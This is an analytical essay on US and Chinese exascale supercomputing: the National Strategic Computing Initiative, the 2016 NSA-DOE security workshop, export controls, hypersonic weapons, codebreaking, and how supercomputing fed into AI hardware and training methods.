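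| Deployment | NASA, FBI, National Institutes of Health, Department of Homeland Security, National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Say what they need from new machines and help to test them |

Very little of the wording is military. The phrase "scientific discovery" appears six times, while "weapon", "military" and "China" do not appear. The closest reference to rivals is "competition with other nations", which is about the economy. The list of agencies has more to do with security, since four of the ten are Defense, Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence research agency. The NNSA and the Office of Science, which funds civilian research, jointly ran the Energy Department's exascale work.

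The military motive was already public when the Initiative began, because a task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2014) had written a year earlier that the Energy Department's leading role in supercomputing came primarily from weapons development and stockpile stewardship. In the White House's *Advancing U.S. Leadership in High-Performance Computing*, the officials Tom Kalil and Jason Miller introduced the Initiative mainly through aircraft design, medicine and weather. They named national security as a third benefit of supercomputing, and their only military example was the design of vehicles that resist roadside bombs. Such public statements are a limited guide to motives, because a government has good reasons to put peaceful uses first.

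AI played an even smaller part. The order did not mention it, and Kalil and Miller described it in half a sentence as one possible use of machines that combined simulation with data analysis. Bringsjord's argument had not become the official reason for building an exascale computer.

### Budgets and missed dates

The order could not supply any money, since Obama made it subject to whatever Congress provided. The Initiative's governing council met within a month, as Szulman (2015) recorded, and delivered its plan on 27 October, the last of the 90 days allowed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later counted 71 efforts under the strategic plan that followed in 2016. Agencies generally received no funding for that plan, so they counted existing work that fitted its goals.

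Exascale was the exception, with the Energy Department committing $2.2 billion to it in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, an average of $440 million a year. That is slightly more than the minimum researchers had asked for in 2013 and more than twice what supporters of Hultgren's bill had reportedly hoped for.

The department's largest effort to make the machines usable was the Exascale Computing Project, which developed software and cost $1.8 billion over seven years (Exascale Computing Project, 2024). The $1.8 billion probably overlaps with the $2.2 billion, so the two figures should not be added. In June 2017 the department also awarded six companies research contracts worth $258 million, according to the Initiative's official page, NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI)*. The contracts were meant to prepare American industry to supply exascale systems and to make it more competitive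 worldwide, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*.

These forecasts show that nearly everyone had been too optimistic about the date. The 2016 forecast comes from eWeek's *U.S. Risks Losing Edge in HPC, Supercomputing, Report Says*.

| Source of forecast | Year of forecast | First exascale machine expected |
|---|---|---|
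| DARPA's original hope | By 2008 | 2015 |
| Net Assessment | 2012 | 2018 |
| JASON | 2013 | 2019–2023 |
| White House | 2015 | Within a decade |
| eWeek | 2016 | 2020, possibly 2023 |
| Energy Department, reported by GAO | 2021 | 2021 |

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first American exascale machine in 2022. JASON had advised the department to abandon the 2020 date, and Frontier arrived within the range JASON had given. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, followed in 2024. The department had originally planned it as a smaller machine for 2019. El Capitan took first place on the TOP500 in November 2024, although the Exascale Computing Project did not expect it to enter service until 2025.

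Diachin (2024), who directed the Exascale Computing Project, called it "on time, under budget and far exceeding expectations" in her final report, *DOE Exascale Computing Project*. The project had its own schedule, so it could be on time even though the computers missed earlier dates. She also called Frontier the world's first exascale machine, which is true of the public ranking, but that ranking leaves out China's unlisted machines.

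### The Initiative after Obama

Obama's order required annual updates to the plan for five years and made them optional after that. President Trump's first administration continued the coordination and published an update, *Pioneering the Future of Computing*, in November 2019. In 2021, under President Biden, GAO criticised the plan for lacking cost estimates, which could make it harder for agencies to find the money they needed. The latest event on the Initiative's official page is a conference session from November 2021.

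The exascale programme outlasted the wider Initiative because it had a budget, a department in charge and three laboratories waiting for machines. Obama's administration started it, Trump's continued to fund it, and all three computers arrived under Biden. The Initiative's broader promises, such as opening supercomputers to small companies, had no comparable funding.

### Was it a reaction to China?

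In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *American Super Computing Leadership Act* (2014), members of Congress described supercomputing as a contest with China. Hultgren reminded the House that a Chinese military university had built the world's fastest computer. Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee said, "We cannot let the Chinese or any other nation beat us in this fight." He also had a local reason to support the bill, because his district included Oak Ridge, which later received Frontier.

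Hultgren drafted his bill before Tianhe-2 took first place on the June 2013 TOP500 list, though the Chinese machine then strengthened his argument for it. AIP's *Science Committee Discusses Exascale Computing Research and Development* (2013) describes how he presented the draft at the hearing on 22 May 2013 where Crawford testified.

Congress also did less than its speeches suggested. Supporters stressed that the 2014 bill authorised no new money. It would have required an independent comparison between an exascale machine and the same investment in smaller ones, an odd condition if the country believed it had to win a race. The House passed the bill, but it died in the Senate, as HPCwire (2015) reported. The House passed a similar one in May 2015, ten weeks before Obama's order. In the two debates, members variously said exascale would be about 50, 100 or 500 times as fast as existing machines,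 when the correct figure for Tianhe-2 was about 30.

Randy Bryant of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said in insideHPC's *Transcript* (2015) that the initiative's aim was much broader than "a stunt of trying to race to the top". He accepted that there was a "desire to move the U.S. ahead", but questioned whether a single benchmark could show who was ahead. He said much of the stimulus for the order came from the president's science advisers, who had complained that federal supercomputing lacked coordination.

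Outside experts disagreed about how much security mattered. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told *Popular Science*, for its article *The Global Race To Build The Fastest Supercomputer*, that China had recently improved its computing for military intelligence and that this was driving some of the American response. Tim Stevens questioned in the same article whether a country needed to be the fastest. He said the exaflop mark was symbolic and the United States could build more computing power when it needed it.

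The programme's pace is better evidence of the effect of competition with China than the speeches are. American machines reached a teraflop in 1997 and a petaflop in 2008, a thousandfold increase in 11 years. At the same rate, an exaflop machine would have arrived in 2019, but Frontier came in 2022. Competition therefore did not make the United States reach exascale earlier than its past record would have predicted, although exascale was technically harder and progress might have been slower still without the programme.

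The first exascale machine, Frontier, went to a laboratory that runs its largest computers for open science, but Popular Science had expected the first one to be used for national security. El Capitan, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, was the last of the three to arrive. This order would be strange if the programme were an urgent response to a Chinese military threat, although Livermore had other large machines to use in the meantime.

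The Initiative therefore looks more like a funded national programme than one side of an arms race in the strict sense. China's success made it easier to argue for and may have helped to win funding, but the technical goal, the weapons laboratories' demands and the worry about American industry all predated Tianhe-2. The programme could still have become more of a race after it began. In 2016 eWeek mentioned reports that exascale might slip to 2023, but the Energy Department later aimed for 2021, and officials may have chosen the earlier date because of China's TaihuLight.

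## China's home-built machines and the US security warning of 2016

Sunway TaihuLight took first place on the TOP500 in June 2016, eleven months after Obama's order. It nearly tripled the HPL record of another Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, using processors that Chinese engineers had designed and made. That September the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Energy Department called a meeting to decide what this meant for the United States. The resulting report is one of the fullest official arguments that losing the lead in supercomputing would endanger American security.

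### Fast processors, slow memory

TaihuLight belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, near Shanghai. Its 2011 predecessor, BlueLight, used a 16-core Chinese processor that could do about 140 billion operations per second. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) reports that TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, had 260 cores and could do just over 3 trillion. With 40,960 of these processors, TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 125 petaflops and reached 93 petaflops on the HPL benchmark. It drew 15.4 megawatts, less than Tianhe-2, which was about a third as fast.

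Some of this efficiency came from having little memory. TaihuLight had 1.31 petabytes, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was about a tenth as fast. The memory was also slow. Each processor could read 136.5 billion bytes per second, and a 64-bit number takes up eight bytes. Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, worked out how much arithmetic the processor could have done while it waited for two numbers to arrive:

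(16 bytes ÷ 136.5 billion bytes per second) × 3.06 trillion operations per second ≈ 359 operations

A program that fetched two numbers and added them would do one operation in that time. HPL avoids most of this waiting for data because it uses each number many times, but many physics simulations cannot. Lockwood suspected that the designers had aimed for first place on the TOP500 rather than for useful science. On the more demanding HPCG test, TaihuLight reached only 0.3% of its peak and came third in that summer's results, behind Tianhe-2 and the K computer.

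Rupp was less critical. He calculated that TaihuLight could do 22.5 operations for each byte it fetched, compared with about 10 for the latest Intel and Nvidia chips. But he pointed out that this ratio had been rising for years on all processors, which made TaihuLight an extreme case of a general trend.

Programmers could also work around the problem. Each small core had a scratchpad, a small memory that the programmer had to manage by hand (Fu, Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2016, *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*). *Solving a trillion unknowns per second with HPGMG on Sunway TaihuLight* describes how programmers reordered the work so that the machine copied less data. This put them first in November 2017 on HPGMG, a benchmark that resembles real simulations more closely than HPL does.

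Three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for supercomputer programs, ran on TaihuLight.

| What the program simulated | Speed | Share of theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds and the atmosphere | 1.5 petaflops | 1.2% |
| Ocean waves worldwide | 30.7 petaflops | 25% |
| How mixed materials separate | 39.7 petaflops | 32% |

The atmosphere program won, although it used the smallest share of the machine's speed. The finalists showed that TaihuLight was a real research computer, even if its design suited HPL unusually well. They also showed that Chinese scientists could now write software for millions of cores, which few of Tianhe-2's early users had managed. But this was open civilian research, so it gives little indication of what the Chinese armed forces did with such machines.

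### A two-day meeting in Maryland

About 60 invited participants met on 28 and 29 September 2016 at a research park of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. NSA-DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), published that December, records that 40 came from government agencies, 10 from industry, and 10 from universities and other organisations. They had to update the Net Assessment of ODNI (2012) and decide how to respond to TaihuLight.

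The participants were impressed. TaihuLight's HPL speed alone exceeded the combined speed of the Energy Department's machines, and they concluded that it was "not a stunt". They also recognised that China's motives were not mainly military. Those who had visited Chinese centres, especially those from industry, said people there saw computing primarily as a way to escape poverty and make better products. But they added that programs for designing reactors and jet engines were good proxies for the tools needed to design weapons.

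The meeting's format favoured alarming conclusions. After a morning of talks, participants split into small groups to develop scenarios in which the United States lost its lead. The agenda had no session on scenarios in which it fell to second place and little else changed. The written instructions already described China as moving rapidly to "peer status". Required reading included a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF had launched the study with a statement, *US Must Up Its Game or Risk Being Surpassed in Supercomputing Race* (2016), which warned that losing the lead would weaken the country's competitiveness and national security.

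The participants acknowledged that they were "not in a position to quantitatively assess the likelihood" of the outcomes they described, but they concluded that losing the lead "will severely compromise our national security" and asked for about ten years of investment well above historical levels. Without even rough probabilities, a workshop can usefully list dangers but cannot show that a particular one deserves a decade of extra spending. The participants knew more about supercomputers than almost anyone else, but many of them worked for agencies, laboratories or companies that would receive the money, so their agreement counts for less than that of 60 people with nothing to gain.

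### From a faster computer to a better weapon

The participants wrote that supercomputers are vital to designing, developing or analysing "many – perhaps almost all" modern weapons and security systems. They listed nuclear weapons, cyber operations, ships, aircraft, encryption, missile defence, precision strikes and hypersonic weapons, but not AI.

This claim is probably true, but its standard is easy to meet. Engineers simulate nearly everything they build, and even the F-22 fighter would meet it, although its designers used a Cray that was slower than an ordinary desktop computer of 2004. To show that a lead in computing matters, the participants needed an example of a weapon that a country could build only because its computers were faster than its rival's. They gave none, writing only that the past 20 years had provided "ample evidence" that engineers put extra computing power to good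 use.

They then asked what would happen if the United States "loses access to the most current HPC technology". A country can lose the lead in supercomputing and still have access to current technology. Britain and France maintain nuclear weapons without ever having had the world's fastest computer, because they can buy or build machines that are good enough.

The participants warned in their summary that losing the lead could "significantly reduce" American nuclear deterrence, and the National Academies made a similar argument in 2023. The report's detailed discussion of national security contains no argument for this. Chinese machines headed ten consecutive TOP500 lists from June 2013 to November 2017, and American laboratories continued to vouch for their warheads throughout that time without a nuclear test. This is only rough evidence, but five years in second place did no visible harm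 to the stockpile. A longer or wider gap might still cause harm slowly, for example if talented people went to work elsewhere, which also worried the participants.

### Hypersonic weapons and the new listings

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and some can manoeuvre on the way to their target. At such speeds the surrounding air becomes hot enough to react chemically and damage the missile's surface. No wind tunnel can reproduce all these conditions at once, so designers depend heavily on simulation. If faster computers give any country a military advantage, it should be visible in the design of hypersonic missiles.

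The US government used this argument in June 2019, when it extended the restrictions it had placed on Tianhe-2's operators in 2015. The Commerce Department added five Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including Sugon, a supercomputer manufacturer, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which had developed the Sunway processors. Officials gave more detail than in 2015, writing that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers and that the Jiangnan institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff.

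In April 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more organisations to its export control list (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). They were the Wuxi supercomputing centre that houses TaihuLight, three other supercomputing centres, the Shanghai centre that designed TaihuLight's processor, and the chip companies Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium. The bureau said that all seven supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, which does not show which organisation did what. Exporters could now expect officials to refuse a licence, whereas in 2015 the government had promised to judge each application on its merits.

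In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputers vital for "many – perhaps almost all" modern weapons, a phrase from the 2016 report, and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples. The decision tightened export controls, although the participants in 2016 had recommended loosening them. They believed that such controls harm American companies and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition".

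The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021), published the day before the listing, gave more specific evidence. It described a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) in Sichuan that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium had designed the machine's processors with American software, and a Taiwanese factory had made them. A longer version of the article, reposted by University of Colorado Boulder (2021), dates the machine to May 2016. In it, Iain Boyd, an engineer at the university, said designers must analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which could take a decade without supercomputers.

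The claim that CARDC used this computer for missiles comes from former American officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous. CARDC's papers about the machine do not discuss hypersonic weapons, and Phytium had told a Taiwanese partner that its customers were civilians. Military use is still very likely, because a major general runs CARDC and the United States has restricted exports to it since 1999 over missile work.

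Even so, this case is poor evidence that a country needs the fastest computer. CARDC's computer was a petaflop machine, roughly a hundredth as fast as TaihuLight. The year before CARDC got it, Ye (2015), a scientist at the centre, complained in *Advances and prospects in hypersonic aerodynamics* that the computers China used for hypersonic research had about a tenth of the capacity of NASA's Pleiades. Pleiades ranked 19th in the world in June 2013, when Tianhe-2 took first place. China had the world's fastest computer, but its hypersonics researchers apparently used much slower ones. In *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*, Chen quoted Chinese computer scientists who dismissed machines such as Tianhe-2 as "face projects".

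Ye thought computing was only one of several limits. China also lacked theory and data for the physical models, its software was hard to use, and its wind tunnels did not measure finely enough. Faster computers do not correct a flawed physical model. American engineers had faster computers, but both test flights of their HTV-2 glider failed, which Ye blamed partly on poor predictions of where smooth airflow over the vehicle would turn turbulent.

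By 2021 China had a medium-range hypersonic glide weapon in service and the United States had none. Mark Lewis, a former director of research at the Pentagon, said the Americans had lost their sense of urgency after 2014, while Chinese scientists read the American research and invested in it. He did not attribute China's lead to computers.

Software may have helped China more than raw computing speed did. The Washington Post's *Tecnología de EUA para misiles hipersónicos de China*, a later investigation reposted in Spanish by an Argentine university, describes how resellers supplied American aerodynamics programs to a Chinese institute. The institute helped design a hypersonic vehicle tested in 2021, but the newspaper could not determine whether it had used the programs for that vehicle. Some hypersonic work needs very little computing power. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes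 Chinese research on a hypersonic weapon that would use an Nvidia module. The module cost a few hundred dollars, and American export rules did not cover it.

Hypersonic weapons are therefore evidence that armed forces need powerful computers, but not that the country with the fastest computer will have the best weapons.

### Codebreaking

The NSA co-hosted the meeting, and encryption was on its list. A lead in speed makes almost no difference to an attacker who tries every possible key. Even if China's LineShine could test a key with each of the roughly 2.2 × 10^18 operations it does per second on HPL, trying every 128-bit key would take:

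2^128 ÷ (2.2 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 5 trillion years

A machine twice as fast would need about 2.5 trillion years.

Attackers do better when they target how two computers agree on a key. In a common method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides publicly choose a prime number and a base, say 23 and 5. One side secretly picks the number 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same calculation and sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 2, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret numbers to find the key. Working out a secret number is easy in this example but extremely hard if the prime has hundreds of digits.

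In 2015 many servers used primes of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues, 2015), usually known as the Logjam study, explained why these were weaker than they looked. Most of the work in the best attack depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and reuse it against everyone with the same prime. Huge numbers of servers shared a few standard primes. For a 512-bit prime, the researchers did the preparation in a week and could then break individual connections in about a minute.

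The researchers estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit prime would take a single processor core around 45 million years. They thought that a government could spend a few hundred million dollars on a machine with specialised chips that would break about one such prime a year. Breaking the most common prime would let the government read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would let it read connections to about two-thirds of the servers for virtual private networks, which companies use to protect their traffic. The researchers noted that leaked NSA documents were consistent with such a break but did not prove it.

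Computing power can therefore bring an advantage in intelligence gathering that HPL does not measure. TaihuLight's 10.6 million cores would have needed over four years to break one 1,024-bit prime, even if each had been as fast as an ordinary core and the work had divided perfectly. Defenders can also easily switch to 2,048-bit primes, which by the usual estimates are about four billion times harder to break, a factor far larger than any plausible lead in computing.

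### Misjudging a rival's weapons

The 2016 report links computers to war most directly through the risk that the United States would misjudge a Chinese weapon. If China used superior computers to develop a weapon with new capabilities, American analysts might be unable to work out how well it performed, and could overestimate or underestimate it. The participants feared that this would distort research spending and defence planning and lead to "incorrect responses to world events". For example, an American president might send ships within range of a missile after underestimating it, or overestimate the missile and order a military build-up that China would see as a threat, creating a security dilemma.

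A mistake of this kind is plausible, but slower computers are an unlikely cause. Before analysts can simulate a foreign missile, they need to know its shape, weight and materials, which a computer cannot supply. If they have that information, they can usually get the same answer on a slower machine, but later. They would get no answer only if the simulation was too large to run or they had no suitable software.

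Events in 2021 came close to what the participants had predicted. China reportedly tested nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles on 27 July and 13 August, though it denied this. The tests "caught US intelligence by surprise", according to a Financial Times report summarised in New Statesman (2021). General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, said they were "very close" to a Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. IEEE Spectrum (2021) predicted more money for American hypersonic research but questioned whether trying to outspend China was wise.

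So an apparent underestimate led within weeks to fears of an overreaction. Neither account attributes the surprise to American computers. Summit, an American machine, was then second on the TOP500 behind Japan's Fugaku, and well ahead of every listed Chinese machine. Officials seem to have misjudged how far the Chinese programme had advanced, which is a matter for intelligence gathering. Intelligence also settled an earlier scare. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful.

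The 2016 report may have contributed to an overestimate of Chinese supercomputing. Feldman (2017), in *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*, observed that Americans tended to exaggerate Chinese achievements in the field. He could not tell whether this came from insecurity, a wish for more government money or legitimate analysis. TaihuLight's HPL speed could mislead readers who overlooked the machine's weak memory.

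### Who supplies the parts

The participants also worried about buying computers from a rival. They compared computing with shipbuilding, where commercial work had moved overseas and the US Navy was left to support expensive suppliers. If the same happened to computers, the government would have to pay for a protected industry or accept foreign machines. A foreign seller could delay deliveries, learn about secret projects from the orders, or leave security weaknesses in the hardware.

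This is the report's best argument, and the United States had already demonstrated it by refusing to let Intel supply Tianhe-2. But dependence on China was a distant prospect. In a presentation to the Energy Department's advisers that included the report's conclusions, Shalf (2017) showed that American manufacturers had supplied nearly half of the listed machines' combined speed. Feldman thought both countries could maintain their own industries and neither could stop the other.

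The participants were right about factories but wrong about where the weak point would be. The Taiwanese company TSMC made Phytium's processors, but it also made chips for the American F-35 fighter and, later, for El Capitan. The United States could therefore have the fastest computer on the TOP500 list and still depend on factories on an island that China claims.

### The forecast for 2020

The participants considered China extremely likely to overtake the United States if nothing changed. Many thought this could happen as early as 2020, but it did not happen on the public ranking.

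| First place from | Machine | Country | HPL speed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | TaihuLight | China | 93 petaflops |
| June 2018 | Summit | United States | 122 petaflops |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 416 petaflops |
| June 2022 | Frontier | United States | 1.1 exaflops |

TaihuLight had fallen to fourth place on the Top500 list by June 2020. Feldman had made a more accurate forecast in March 2017, when he expected three new Energy Department machines to beat it within 18 months. Summit did so on time, and Sierra, at Livermore, did so about two months late. The third, Aurora, did not enter the list until November 2023.

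The forecast did better on other measures. In 2020, China had about twice as many machines on the list as the United States. It also seems to have reached exascale in 2021, about a year before the United States. The forecast was therefore slightly early about raw speed and wrong about the public ranking.

The forecast's wording makes its accuracy hard to judge. It assumed no change in policy, but the United States then spent heavily on exascale computing, partly under plans that predated the meeting. The meeting's instructions also defined leadership in terms of people, applications, systems and technology, without explaining how to combine them.

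### Exascale machines that nobody announced

In 2017 China had three competing exascale projects. Sugon's project used processor technology licensed from the American company AMD, and there is no good evidence that it produced an exascale machine after the 2019 listing. The other two used Chinese processors and led to Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight.

OceanLight became known in 2021 through a paper that won the Gordon Bell Prize. Google had claimed that its quantum processor could do in minutes a calculation that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. A Chinese team reported doing the equivalent work in 304 seconds on "a new Sunway supercomputer". They gave no HPL score. But they had used 107,520 processors, and the specifications of that type of processor put its peak at about 14 teraflops in double precision, so outsiders could estimate the peak of the whole machine:

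107,520 × 14 teraflops ≈ 1.5 exaflops

Press reports that October put OceanLight's peak at about 1.3 exaflops and its HPL speed, supposedly reached in March, at just over one exaflop. Frontier passed one exaflop in May 2022. Basic facts about OceanLight remained uncertain. Lockwood, in *Sunway TaihuLight*, thought it was an upgrade of TaihuLight but allowed that it might be a separate machine.

Less is known about Tianhe-3, one of China's first exascale machines. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that CARDC, an institute that works on hypersonic missiles, was developing it with Phytium, the National University of Defense Technology and the Tianjin supercomputing centre. CARDC's involvement gives China a military reason to keep quiet about the machine, in addition to the fear of sanctions that Chinese researchers mentioned to Jack Dongarra.

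After China stopped submitting machines to the TOP500, outsiders could still learn something about its supercomputers. Their two estimates of OceanLight's peak performance differ by only about 15%, which hardly matters for military planning. But they could no longer count Chinese machines or see how fast new ones appeared. Scientific papers are a slower source, appearing months or years later and only if the researchers are allowed to publish. The most important military question is who uses a machine and for what, and the ranking had never shown that.

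Governments also have sources that the public does not. In 2026 a hacker offered for sale files said to come from the Tianjin centre. If they are genuine, somebody spent about six months copying them. Underhill (2026) treated the theft as an allegation in *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China's Tianjin Supercomputing Hub*. The security consultant Dakota Cary told Yee that many interested governments "may already have the data".

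Chinese secrecy has therefore probably misled intelligence agencies less than it has misled legislators, journalists and scientists, who rely on public figures when they argue about budgets and export controls. American policy is partly responsible for the secrecy, because each round of listings gave Chinese centres another reason to hide their machines. Hidden machines are also easier to portray as a threat.

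## What exascale programmes gave AI and how the two kinds of machine now differ

OceanLight, one of the exascale machines that China kept off the TOP500 list, was probably the world's most powerful computer for AI arithmetic in 2021. It took the lead from Summit and lost it to Frontier, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This ranking comes from Pilz and colleagues, who compared the machines they knew of by theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Public-sector machines led until 2023. In the table, one H100-equivalent is the 16-bit speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second.

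| Date | Leading known machine | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3,492 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | OceanLight | Chinese state | 6,008 | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14,566 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,576 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

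The public machines did little to produce the leading AI models of those years. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Summit had a theoretical speed of 3.46 × 10^18 operations per second, and large training runs typically reach about 40% of the theoretical figure, so Summit would have needed:

3.1 × 10^23 ÷ (0.4 × 3.46 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 224,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 days

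Summit might well have fallen short of 40%, but even at 10% the run would have taken only ten days. OpenAI instead used a cluster that Microsoft had built for it. The US government therefore owned enough computing power to train the best-known language model of 2020, but Oak Ridge shared Summit's time among many scientific projects, and one very large text-predicting program was not an obvious candidate. Academic groups built about 65% of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 but only 10% in 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite.

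Supercomputing programmes may still have helped AI indirectly, through the technology they paid for and the people they trained.

### Chips, networks and cooling

Supercomputing centres were early large buyers of GPUs. China's Tianhe-1A had 7,168 Nvidia GPUs in 2010, and Oak Ridge's Titan had 18,688 in 2012. These customers gave Nvidia a reason to improve double-precision performance and add error-correcting memory to a product it had designed for games.

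AI researchers could manage without either improvement. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the present boom, in less than a week. Nvidia also made most of its money from gaming. In the year to January 2016, data centres of all kinds brought in $339 million of its $5 billion revenue. Without the laboratories, Nvidia's data centre products would probably have been weaker for some years, but AI researchers would still have had cheap GPUs.

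They would probably also have had CUDA, the software Nvidia released in 2007 to let people use GPUs for general computing. Its lead developer had worked at Stanford on a language first designed for an experimental supercomputer. CUDA therefore owes something to supercomputing research, though not to the exascale programme, which came later.

By the time Summit arrived in 2018, the influence had started to reverse, with AI shaping the chips that supercomputers used. Summit's 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips contained special units for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which Nvidia had added with AI in mind.

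Exascale money mattered more to AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, than to Nvidia. AMD was one of six companies that shared $258 million in Energy Department research contracts in 2017, and it supplied the accelerators for Frontier and El Capitan. Microsoft and Meta bought a chip closely related to El Capitan's for AI work, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips drawing up to six gigawatts. Without the laboratories' orders, AMD might have entered the AI chip market years later. Such a delay would probably have affected prices more than AI capabilities, because companies trained nearly all the leading models on chips from Nvidia or Google.

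Supercomputing centres also provided an early market for InfiniBand, a fast way to connect processors, which spread through them in the 2000s. In 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy its main supplier, Mellanox, for $6.9 billion, and many AI companies then used InfiniBand to link their GPUs. Without that early market, those companies would have had to adapt ordinary Ethernet sooner, as xAI later did for Colossus.

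Liquid cooling is a smaller example. More than a decade ago, when it seemed exotic, Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began urging Intel, AMD and Nvidia to work on it. It is now common, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. AI companies would have had to develop it anyway once their chips became too hot for air cooling, but they could start from working systems.

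### Parallel programming

AI probably benefited more from methods for making thousands of processors work together than from any single chip. Supercomputer programmers have relied on the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of commands for sending data between processors, for three decades. One of its basic operations combines numbers from every processor and sends the result back to all of them.

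AI training uses this operation constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each processor has a copy of the model and a different share of the training examples. Each processor calculates how the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, should change to fit its examples better. Before the next step, all the processors need the average of these changes. If four processors calculate changes of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for one parameter, each must end up with 3.

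Sending everything to one processor would create a queue, which gets worse as the machine grows. A better method arranges the processors in a ring, and each repeatedly passes a small piece of the data to its neighbour. For p processors:

data each processor sends = 2 × (p − 1)/p × size of the model

Each processor sends 1.5 times the size of the model when there are four processors and just under twice its size when there are 1,000, so adding processors hardly increases the amount each one sends. In 2017, engineers at the Chinese internet company Baidu promoted this method, which they said came from supercomputing.

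Cloud companies had developed tools such as MapReduce, which keep working well when hardware fails but add a lot of overhead. According to the National Academies, some later systems for training neural networks used MPI or something close to it and gave up part of this protection against failure. AI engineers thus chose the supercomputing approach when speed mattered. But its methods were public and not especially hard to rediscover, so if they hadn't already existed, companies might have lost months rather than years.

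People who knew these methods also moved to the AI industry. Glenn Lockwood, the engineer who criticised TaihuLight's slow memory, left a national laboratory for Microsoft in 2022 and worked on its AI supercomputers. His move suggests how skills from public machines could reach companies even when those machines were no longer competitive, though one career does not show how many people moved. Few employers outside public laboratories had machines on which engineers could learn to run a program across tens of thousands of processors, although companies could have trained such engineers themselves.

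### Language models on Frontier and OceanLight

Both countries eventually tried large language models on their exascale machines. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers tested the training of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs, about 8% of the total. Training ran at 32% of the chips' theoretical speed, a respectable result for hardware that few people had used this way. The researchers were measuring speed and did not produce a finished model.

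In 2022, Chinese researchers had shown that OceanLight could handle a model with up to 174 trillion parameters, more than the usual estimate of the number of connections in a human brain. But this was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text. A large model also needs enough training on good data to be capable, and the test mainly measured the machine's capacity and speed.

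Neither experiment led to a model that rivalled those of the leading companies. The work on Frontier did give AMD's customers more guidance on training with its chips than they would otherwise have had. The OceanLight experiment probably made little difference to Chinese AI, since the country's best-known models came from companies using GPUs.

### How the hardware diverged

Machines for physics and machines for AI still share many parts, but their designers now spend money on different things.

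| | El Capitan | LineShine | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US government | Public centre in Shenzhen | xAI |
| Main chips | About 46,000 AMD chips combining a processor and a GPU | 45,360 Chinese processors | 200,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Double-precision speed on HPL | 1.809 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops | Not submitted |
| Theoretical 16-bit speed | About 44 exaflops | About 11 exaflops | About 198 exaflops |
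| Network | Slingshot-11 | LingQi, a Chinese design | Nvidia Ethernet |
| Power | 30 MW | 42 MW | About 300 MW |
| Hardware cost | $600 million | Not published | About $7 billion |

Lower-precision arithmetic needs smaller circuits. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. Double precision has 53 significant binary digits and a common 16-bit AI format has 8, so a double-precision multiplier is about (53 ÷ 8)² ≈ 44 times as large, and dozens of the smaller ones fit in the same space. Sixteen-bit numbers also take up a quarter as much memory as double-precision numbers, so a chip can fetch four times as many in the same time.

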